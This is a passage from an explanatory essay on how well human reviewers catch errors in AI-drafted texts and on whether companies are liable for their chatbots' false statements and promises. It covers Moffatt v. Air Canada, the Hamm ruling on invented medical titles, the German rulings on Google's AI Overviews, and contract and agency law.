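The agency then doubles the number of letters to 20,000 without hiring more reviewers. The reviewers now have half as long for each letter, and their catch rate falls to 40%. The agency sends out 20,000 × 0.03 × 0.6 = 360 faulty letters, so three times as many people receive wrong information as before.

| Situation | Letters | Error rate | Catch rate | Faulty letters sent |
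|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 3% | 60% | 120 |
| Volume doubles, review weakens | 20,000 | 3% | 40% | 360 |
| The same, with a better model | 20,000 | 1% | 40% | 120 |
| Better model, no review at all | 20,000 | 1% | 0% | 200 |

In the bottom row, the model errs in 1% of letters, so the agency could abolish review and still send a smaller proportion of faulty letters than at the start (1% against 1.2%). A more accurate model can therefore reduce harm even if it makes reviewers complacent. But review would have prevented some of those 200 faulty letters, and the percentages don't reflect how serious each error is.

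The fall from 60% to 40% is an assumption. None of the experiments above varied the number of drafts or the time allowed, so they don't show how much the catch rate drops under pressure. An agency could measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in a sample of drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, then removing any the reviewers miss before the letters go out.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

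Links to sources help people catch errors a little. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no factual questions along with a model's answer. When the answer was wrong and came without links or an explanation, people agreed with it 78% of the time. Adding links reduced this to 68%, while adding an explanation raised it to 83%. With both, agreement was 77%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

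People clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered one. The links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong. Links make the second step of review easier, but reviewers still have to open them. They may help more if they lead straight to the relevant sentence in the rules. Gosciak and colleagues suggest word-for-word citations for this reason, but warn that staff need time and motivation to use them. Nearly 37% of their participants failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely.

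A forced check makes the reviewer think before approving a draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such checks on 214 people, who reviewed AI-generated plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

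People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against people who had no check. The experiment gives little reason to think forced checks beat ordinary review, though it suggests that some questions work better than others. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so an institution shouldn't choose its checks by asking staff which one they like.

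Changing the kind of help the AI gives had a larger effect. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the legal provision that applied to a piece of illegal online content. Some received a conventional AI recommendation with an explanation. Others received "evaluative" help, which set out evidence for and against the options and left the choice to the person. When the AI was wrong, the evaluative group still chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group. Wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer were harder to catch than those clearly off the subject. A drafting tool might similarly show the officer both dates in the files and let the officer choose which one applies. This suits a letter with a few decisive facts better than a long report.

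Showing people how confident a model is has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies highlighted uncertain passages or added phrases such as "I'm not sure", and that only some of these signals helped people rely on models appropriately. Gosciak and colleagues add that confidence scores may do little to improve accuracy when people and models tend to make the same mistakes. There is also limited evidence that warnings help, and they may make people distrust correct answers.

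A second reader can be a machine or another person. The main difficulty with a machine proofreader is that errors are rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose it flags 90% of the 300 faulty drafts in the invented example, but also 10% of the 9,700 sound ones. Staff would have to examine 1,240 drafts to find 270 faulty ones. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested a machine proofreader on 1,000 radiology reports. A version that made three passes more than doubled the share of alarms that were correct, without detecting fewer errors, and cut the number of reports a person had to review from 192 to 88.

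Few studies have tested adding a second human reader for model-written drafts. If one reader caught 60% of errors, 120 of the 300 faulty letters would go out. A second reader who independently caught 60% would reduce that to 48. Real reviewers are unlikely to miss errors independently, because a smooth sentence that fools one may fool the other, and each may leave the hard checking to their colleague.

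### Comparison with people writing alone

People also make mistakes when they write without a model, and they miss mistakes in each other's work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. Judging AI drafting fairly requires comparing the letters an institution sends with those its staff would have sent without AI.

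The researchers in Gosciak's trial also tested its questions on a real chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. The chatbot would have scored between 76% and 82% on the 45-question tests, compared with 49% for the caseworkers alone. The comparison puts the caseworkers at a disadvantage, because the questions were deliberately difficult and they had agreed not to look anything up, whereas at work they can consult a manual. Still, a client with an unusual question might well have done better with the chatbot's answer than with one from a caseworker's memory.

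Newer models may do better still, but they also make mistakes. In October 2026 the best model scored 77% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests how well models help with food benefits but uses different questions from the trial.

Clinicians and AI models were about equally accurate in summarizing patient records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated records. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and, it appears, 12 in those written by clinicians. The AI's summary got the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases. The AI wrote in one summary that a patient's diabetes medication was increased because control had worsened, when the real reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. A reviewer could catch that error only by checking the full record, because the invented reason is medically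 plausible.

The quality of human work also depends heavily on conditions. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's unemployment office, where officials called adjudicators write follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators produced 788 sets of questions for past claims, with a model's help in some weeks and without it in others. The office's quality reviewers then compared the sets without knowing who or what had written them. The model's help made no clear difference to quality and saved only four seconds on average.

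The reviewers also compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions the office had sent. They preferred the model's drafts in 54% of cases and the office's questions in 31%, though with only 90 comparisons this could be chance. When adjudicators in the trial worked without the model, the reviewers preferred their questions to the old ones by a similar margin, 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The participants may have been unusually skilled, they may have taken more care because researchers were studying them, and they had no backlog to clear. If the lack of a backlog was the main reason, an office could get much of the improvement by giving its staff more time.

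## Company liability for false information from a chatbot

No employee approves a chatbot's live answers before customers read them, so several companies have argued that false answers aren't the company's own statements. Courts in Canada and Germany have mostly rejected this argument, though a Berlin court accepted a version of it for Google's search summaries.

### The bereavement fare

The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could get the reduced rate if they filled in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words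 "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

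Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means a false statement made without reasonable care. A claimant has to prove five things:

1. The company owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The company's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
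3. The company made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The fourth element was the closest call, because the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The chatbot's answer gave a deadline and named the form to use, so Moffatt had little reason to look further, though a stricter tribunal might have expected someone about to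 spend $800 to click the link.

Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

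The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, which an employee had estimated by phone at about $380 each way. The decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, so by its own figures Moffatt should have received $20 more.

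The case is famous but weak as legal authority. Rivers decided a small claim on written submissions, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a company that did produce such terms might do better. The airline also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the finding of negligence gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

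Nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot was a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have picked an answer that an employee had written. The screenshot was also crucial, because without it Moffatt would have needed the airline's own record of the conversation, if the airline had kept one.

### The doctors' invented titles

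A higher court examined the argument about autonomy in much more detail two years later. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided case 4 UKl 3/25 against Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments such as Botox. Its managing directors are two doctors known to the German public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination.

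On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on Aesthetify's website answered three questions about them. It said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine when asked which specialist title they held, and specialists in aesthetic treatments when asked whether they were specialists. The last two titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

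A consumer association demanded that Aesthetify promise not to repeat the claims, accept a penalty for any breach, and pay €260 towards the association's costs. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed. A new instruction required the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter stopped the word from appearing in its answers. The company admitted that the answers had been false but refused to sign the promise, and the association sued.

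Aesthetify's defence resembled Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. The company said the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it answered. An outside firm had built the chatbot and, according to Aesthetify, had trained it only on the company's own web pages and lists of common questions, which contained nothing false about the directors. Aesthetify added that nobody could tell whether the errors were caused by the wording of the questions put to the chatbot, faulty training data or a missing safeguard.

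The court still held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. German unfair-competition law forbids misleading commercial acts, and a company can perform such an act through a machine. The court relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a program that assembled contracts from customers' answers to a series of questions. The Federal Court had attributed the contracts to the company behind the program, although no employee helped write any individual contract.

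The Hamm judges admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because people had written the contract program's blocks of text in advance. They thought this made no difference, since both programs handled each request without human involvement. But it does make some difference, because someone had approved every clause the contract program could produce, while nobody at Aesthetify had approved the title "specialist in aesthetic medicine".

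The court's argument from control is stronger. Aesthetify ran the chatbot and set the limits on its answers. It could change those limits easily, as the instruction and the filter showed. Although no person had decided on the individual answers, Aesthetify and its contractor had decided to put the chatbot on the website with this configuration. The court therefore called the chatbot a technical means that the company used to communicate with potential patients. The law firm Härting concludes that a company with enough influence over its AI system can't escape liability by calling the system's inner workings a black box.

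Aesthetify also invoked milder rules for businesses whose services other people misuse. An online marketplace, for example, has to take reasonable steps against unlawful offers by its sellers, but it isn't treated as the seller. The court replied that these rules concern wrongs by third parties, and that Aesthetify had broken the law itself because the chatbot wasn't a third party.

The judges added that the company would have lost even under the milder rules, because it could have foreseen the error. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is a specialist. Aesthetify knew this, since its website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked there. A careful company would have expected customers to ask the same about its well-known directors and realised that the model might invent an answer. Because the fix was easy, the court thought it reasonable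 to expect Aesthetify to make it before launching the chatbot.

This reasoning relies partly on hindsight, because a company that can easily block a false answer once it has learned of it couldn't necessarily have predicted it. The argument still holds because the court applied it to one obvious and important question. A company can test the twenty questions whose answers customers are most likely to act on, even though it can't test everything they might ask. Foreseeability didn't affect the outcome for Aesthetify, because under the court's main reasoning the company is responsible for its chatbot's statements whether or not it could have foreseen them.

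The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for a false statement that a user provokes with a slanted question. It considered the association's questions neutral. The second question assumed that the doctors held a specialist title, but that claim came from the chatbot's previous answer. Some limit on liability seems sensible, because otherwise a competitor could use slanted questions to get a false claim from a company's chatbot and then sue over it.

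The order forbids Aesthetify from repeating the three claims and requires it to pay the €260. A breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The association didn't have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot, because the law covers statements that are likely to mislead.

The order binds the company, Aesthetify, although some summaries say otherwise. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the two doctors responsible for what the chatbot said, but they weren't defendants. The order affects them personally only because a court could order detention instead of a fine if Aesthetify breached it, and they would have to serve the detention as managing directors.

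The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note by the law firm CMS, which also reports permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper describes the case as on appeal, but permission to appeal doesn't by itself show that Aesthetify has done so.

### Google's AI Overviews

Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots misstated facts about the companies' own business. Google's AI Overviews are mostly about other people. A model writes these summaries in response to a search, and they appear above the ordinary results with links to web pages. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that the summaries are Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026).

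Two related publishers brought the case. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete function had suggested. One overview began with a yes and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and often changed its name to make itself harder to trace. A second overview, six days later, added that the shop cited telephone calls that had never taken place and billed people unexpectedly for services such as company listings. Both linked the publishers to companies that, according to a sworn statement, they had no connection with. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers.

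German courts have long protected search engines from most claims of this kind. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search operator must act only after someone has told it of an obvious violation. The operator can't be expected to check every page it lists, and people couldn't find their way around the internet without search engines. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that an indirect interferer, such as a search engine that lists other people's pages, is liable only after notice, while a direct interferer is liable for its own content.

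The Munich court treated Google as directly liable because the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and advised readers what to do, rather than merely listing results. Google had also introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to the invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or said that they kept changing names. These claims appeared only in the overview, so they couldn't be other people's content that Google was passing on.

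The court's last reason was that victims could otherwise be left without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a company would have no recourse against a falsehood that took some investigation to expose. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls this the judgment's most consequential passage. It is also the easiest to attack on appeal, because the lack of a remedy is a good reason to want somebody to be liable but doesn't show that Google made the statement. The invented claims are better evidence that it did.

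The court also found that Google didn't deserve the protection that search engines have. It reasoned that people can find their way around the internet through links without needing overviews, and that Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. The judges left open whether this duty to check begins only when someone complains. The publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form on 2 February, and a similar text still appeared eight days later.

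Two of the publishers' requests failed. One overview said that they worked with a certain debt-collection agency. The court didn't think this claim was damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. They also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in dubious ways, but neither overview contained that claim. Readers might have inferred it, but the court wouldn't ban an inference. A company therefore isn't liable for everything that a generated text says or suggests, even when the text is attributed to the company.

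Google lost on free speech. The court classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, and German law normally protects even harsh opinions. But this one rested on false facts, and the court gave it less weight because an algorithm produced it and it expressed no person's conviction. So Google was responsible for the text as a speaker but did not get a speaker's full protection. These results are consistent because a company can be responsible for words that nobody there believes, as Lackey's example of the tobacco company's spokesperson shows, and such words have less claim to protection as opinion.

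The injunction is preliminary and applies beyond Germany. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision and that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It then announced an appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

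### The Berlin ruling and three other cases

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court took a very different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's overviews named its brands when people searched for cheap imitations. It also objected to AI Mode, a version of Google search that lets users ask follow-up questions. Both features listed sellers of "scent twins" for particular perfumes and linked to their shops.

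The Berlin court rejected the claim. To infringe a trade mark under EU law, a company has to use the mark in its own commercial communication and control that use. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user would see the overview as a "new search result format" that summarised other people's pages, even if Google added no disclaimer and the text didn't refer to its sources. Google also had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what others had published. A separate claim under competition law failed because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete.

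The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the Berlin ruling as the opposite of the Munich one. The two courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The perfume company objected to the use of its brand names in a summary of other websites, and didn't base its case on claims the model invented. Whether Google "used" a trade mark is also a narrower question than whether it made a statement. A court could follow both rulings by treating an overview as Google's own statement when it adds claims not in its sources, and as a search result when it repeats what the sources say.

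But the Munich court went further than that compromise by also banning claims that may have come from customer reviews, such as the claim that the publishers demanded payment from people who had already paid. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them. The two courts disagree about control. The Munich judges looked at who designs and runs the algorithms, while the Berlin judges looked at who supplies the information and whether Google picks the sources for an answer. Neither court binds the other, so only a higher court can settle the matter.

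Three other German decisions lean towards the Munich ruling. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but dismissed the case because the summary wasn't false. Vetrugno reports that in the same month a Hamburg court protected a claimant's personality rights against a chatbot's fabrication. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that a court in Aachen granted an interim injunction over answers in AI Mode about a chief physician. The answers included false claims that the physician had harassed a secretary on a business trip and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The model had apparently attached the physician's name to reports about another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles it linked to didn't mention the physician.

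Vetrugno sees the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm rulings as converging, and the Aachen order fits that pattern. But the law on search summaries is not yet settled, because the Munich and Aachen orders are preliminary, the Frankfurt claim failed on its facts, and the Berlin court ruled the other way.

### The chatbot as an instrument

The four main rulings are as follows:

| Court | Disputed text | Who complained | Whose text it was | Result |
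|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | A wrong refund rule | The customer who relied on it | The airline's | $812.02 |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamm | Invented specialist titles | A consumer association | The cosmetic company's | Injunction and €260 |
| LG München I | Invented links to scams | The publishers it described | Google's | Interim injunction |
| LG Berlin II | Lists of imitation perfumes | A perfume company | Other websites' | Claim rejected |

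None of these courts treated the AI as an agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. The Canadian tribunal called the chatbot part of a website, and the Hamm court called it a technical means. The Munich court attributed the overview to Google because Google provided and controlled the system. Even the Berlin court, which held that the overviews weren't Google's own content, saw them as a way of displaying what other people had written.

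The difference between an agent and an instrument matters because an agent can exceed their authority. If a shop assistant promises a customer a free car, the shop can argue that the assistant had no power to do so, and a court then has to decide what the customer was entitled to believe. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so a company that uses one to inform its customers can't say that the instrument acted on its own, just as it couldn't blame a printing press for a misprinted price list.

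This approach also avoids the problem that a live answer poses for Lackey's account of group assertion, which requires a spokesperson who intends to convey the message. In these cases, it was enough that the company had decided to use the system and could influence it. The approach addresses Matthias's argument in a similar way. The Hamm court accepted that the chatbot answered without human involvement and in a way that outsiders couldn't trace, but held the company responsible because of its earlier decisions.

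A claimant therefore doesn't have to trace the error to establish whose statement it was. Aesthetify argued that nobody could identify the cause, which was probably true but made no difference. Tracing still matters to the company, which has to stop the error from recurring, and to any later dispute with the supplier. But the company can't avoid liability to third parties by blaming the supplier. Under German competition law, a company is responsible for its contractors, so Aesthetify was responsible for the work of the firm that built its chatbot.

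Treating the system as an instrument settles whose statement it was, but not whether the company is liable. Moffatt still had to prove carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. The German claimants didn't have to prove any of these because they wanted to stop the statements rather than recover money. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for their chatbots. That fairly describes the German injunctions but overstates the Canadian ruling. An airline that could show careful testing and regular checks might have argued that it wasn't negligent, but the same evidence wouldn't have prevented the injunction against Aesthetify.

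As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable American decision, though California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

The weak point of the instrument theory is that companies have different degrees of control over their chatbots. Google builds its own models, while a small clinic may rent a chatbot whose workings it doesn't understand and can adjust only through a settings page. The Hamm court considered it enough that the company could have the chatbot reprogrammed, and didn't require technical mastery. A clinic that can't have its chatbot reprogrammed can still switch it off.

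The Berlin ruling also does little to help companies with customer-service chatbots, because its reasoning depends on users seeing that a search engine summarises other people's pages. The law firm SKW Schwarz, comparing two of the German decisions, concludes that a provider loses its special protection once people understand the output as the provider's own statement. When an airline's chatbot explains the airline's refund rules, a customer can attribute the answer only to the airline.

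### The defence that everyone knows AI makes mistakes

Aesthetify and Google both argued that the public knows AI is unreliable and checks its output. Aesthetify said potential patients would look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were correct. Google said users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly.

The Hamm court found no basis for assuming such general distrust. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it had expected customers to disbelieve it. The Munich court accepted that users might be able to check an overview, and might even know that they should. But a speaker doesn't normally escape liability for a statement just because users could disprove it through further research. The court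 compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline even if the article corrects the impression it gives, because many people read only the headline.

The experiments on human review support the courts on this point. The Hamm court cited no study for its view that people trust machines, but participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues usually accepted a model's wrong answers and seldom opened the links. Checking the links doesn't always help either. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Google's overviews answered 91% of questions correctly, but the linked sources didn't support 56% of those correct answers. People may well know that AI makes mistakes and still believe the answer they get, especially if most earlier answers were right.

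General knowledge is different from a warning that the company displays. None of the three courts that ruled against companies had to decide what effect a clear warning next to the answer would have. The Munich court remarked that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Whether such a hint would have changed the result probably depends on the kind of claim.

A disclaimer has the best chance against a customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation, because that customer must have reasonably relied on the statement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (House of Lords, 1963), a bank gave a careless credit reference but escaped liability because it had expressly given the reference "without responsibility". Moffatt's claim would have been much harder if Air Canada's chatbot had said beside its answer that it couldn't confirm refund rules and that only the linked page applied. A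 line in the website's terms saying that AI can make mistakes would have helped the airline far less, because customers couldn't tell from it which answers to doubt, and a confident answer with a 90-day deadline encourages them to ignore it.

A general warning would probably do little against a claim like the one in Hamm, which depends on whether the answer is likely to mislead an average consumer into a decision such as booking an appointment. Aesthetify's chatbot stated a professional qualification as a fact and offered an appointment in the same message. A small notice about possible errors wouldn't tell patients that this particular fact was false.

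Disclaimers are weakest when the false statement is about someone other than the user. The physician in the Aachen case never used the chatbot or accepted its terms. A warning might lead some readers to doubt the story about a conviction, but others would still remember it, and the physician had no say in whether Google took that risk. The Munich court's comparison with headlines supports this conclusion, since it holds the speaker responsible for what hurried readers take in.

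If a company warns customers strongly enough to make relying on its chatbot unreasonable, it also gives them little reason to use the chatbot. The Munich court noted that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link. More accurate chatbots don't solve this problem, because customers can more reasonably rely on them. A company will then find it harder to argue that a customer should have known better.

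Restricting what a chatbot can say is safer than warning people not to believe it, because restrictions prevent some false statements, while a disclaimer only affects who bears the loss from them. The second version of Aesthetify's chatbot gave a neutral reply to questions about specialist titles. An airline's chatbot could likewise quote the refund policy instead of paraphrasing it, or pass the question to an employee.

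## Whether a chatbot's promise binds the company

A chatbot can wrongly describe something that already exists, such as a refund policy, or it can offer something new. "Our policy allows claims within 90 days" is a statement of fact, which is true or false when the customer reads it. "We'll sell you this laptop for £400" is a promise, which is neither true nor false, so any dispute is about whether the company has to keep it.

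The difference affects how much a customer can recover. Suppose the laptop costs £500 everywhere else, and the shop refuses to honour the chatbot's price and refunds the customer. If a court treats the message as a misrepresentation, it tries to put the customer back where they started, so it would probably award nothing beyond the refund. If the message created a contract, the court tries to give the customer what the shop promised, which here means the extra £100 that the laptop costs elsewhere.

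Some chatbot answers can be read as both a statement of fact and a promise. The tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot's answer as a false statement about a refund rule, but Moffatt could also have argued that it was a promise that became part of the ticket contract.

### What a reasonable customer would understand

In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, a contract usually needs an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange. Courts judge whether the parties agreed by how a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood their words and conduct, not by what they privately intended. If a shop assistant quotes £400 for a laptop and the customer pays, it makes no difference that the assistant was thinking of a different laptop. So a company can't escape a chatbot's offer just by proving that no employee meant it or knew about it.

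Companies were making contracts through machines long before chatbots existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money. In 2007 the English High Court held that when software automatically issued a policy under rules an insurer had set, the policy bound the insurer even if nobody there yet knew about it.

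The same test protects a company whose offer is obviously a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per skin, making the skins about two-thirds cheaper than intended. The earlier negotiations and trade custom had both used prices per skin, so the judge held that the buyer couldn't reasonably have thought the sellers meant the quoted price. Singapore's courts took a similar view in *Digilandmall.com* (2005), where buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each after a website error changed the price from S$3,854.

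A promise also has to be definite. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reproduces a federal ruling from California, *Smith v. Substack*. Smith had sent the publishing platform Substack twenty to thirty complaints and queries about a blog it hosted, and got no reply. He then asked its support chatbot whether Substack responded to complaints, and it answered, "Yes, we respond to all complaints." When Substack still didn't reply, he sued for promissory estoppel, which lets an American court enforce a promise without a contract if someone relied on it and was harmed as a result.

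The judge dismissed the claim because the chatbot hadn't stated how or when Substack would respond, and because Smith hadn't spent substantial effort or money in reliance on its answers. He had filed a police complaint and later withdrawn it. The claim would have failed for the same reasons if an employee had made the promise.

### Why a program is not an agent

When an employee makes a promise, a court may also have to decide whether the employee had the power to make it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if, based on what the principal (here, the company) has communicated, the agent reasonably believes the principal wants the agent to act. Someone has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes they may act for the principal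 and that belief is traceable to something the principal did.

Suppose a car dealer privately tells a salesperson never to sell a certain car for less than £20,000. The salesperson then has no actual authority to sell it for £19,000. But the dealer gave them a desk in the showroom and the title of sales manager, so they have apparent authority and a sale at that price stands. A cleaner who sold the car would have neither kind of authority. The dealer could still ratify the cleaner's sale, which means approving it afterwards with knowledge of the important facts. Keeping the buyer's money might be enough.

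DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case that shows how far apparent authority goes. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used a Recovery Express email address to order old railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which shared an office with the man and had given him the address. The court held that the address showed some connection with the company but didn't give him power to buy railcars for it. The judge reasoned that otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

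In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), the company had to honor a promise its agent wasn't authorized to make. The agent hired singers for recitals that demonstrated the accuracy of Edison's records. Edison had authorized the agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised it unconditionally. The secret limit didn't protect Edison because unconditional payment was normal in the music business, so the singers had no reason to suspect a limit.

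None of this applies directly to a chatbot. Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship in which both sides consent and the agent owes the principal loyalty. DeMott explains that an agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties, so only a person, which includes a company, can be one. A program is an instrumentality of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" unconnected with the job, but DeMott denies that a program's malfunction is comparable, even if nobody anticipated it. The courts took the same view of the machine in *Moffatt* and in the Hamm case about invented medical titles.

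*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, would apply apparent authority anyway, arguing that a branded interface, an official customer-service role and conversational assurances give customers reason to rely on a chatbot. This stretches the doctrine but would seldom change the result, because the court has to decide what a reasonable customer would think the company had offered, whether the chatbot is a tool or something like an agent. Kidd suggests that a hidden instruction such as "never offer discounts" shouldn't protect the company. CSX suggests that a logo alone shouldn't make every offer believable, since a support chatbot's role may cover refund rules but not the sale of a car.

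Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying agency law directly to software. They would use it as a list of harms to prevent, and prevent many of them through APIs, the fixed interfaces through which one program requests actions from another. For example, a shop could require its chatbot to request discounts through pricing software that rejects anything above 10%. The chatbot could not apply a larger discount, though it could still write a message offering one.

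Desai and Riedl also mention a business whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices, which its chief executive then honoured. If a human agent had quoted those prices, honouring them could be ratification. A program isn't an agent, so the neater legal explanation is that the company itself adopted the prices once it knew about them.

### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislators have dealt with automated contracts without treating programs as legal agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, is law in every American state except New York, according to the law firm Proskauer. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without human review, but its official commentary treats such programs as tools.

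Under Maine's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a program can form a contract with a person or with another program, even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. Other law determines the terms. UETA therefore removes the objection that no employee saw the chatbot's message, but it does not settle whether the message was an offer that a reasonable customer would believe.

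UETA protects customers from their mistakes more than it protects companies from theirs. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a program can undo the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. A company whose program makes the error has no such right and must rely on its contract or the general law of mistake. The drafters assumed that programs would act only within preset limits, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts to adapt the Act's definition to cover them.

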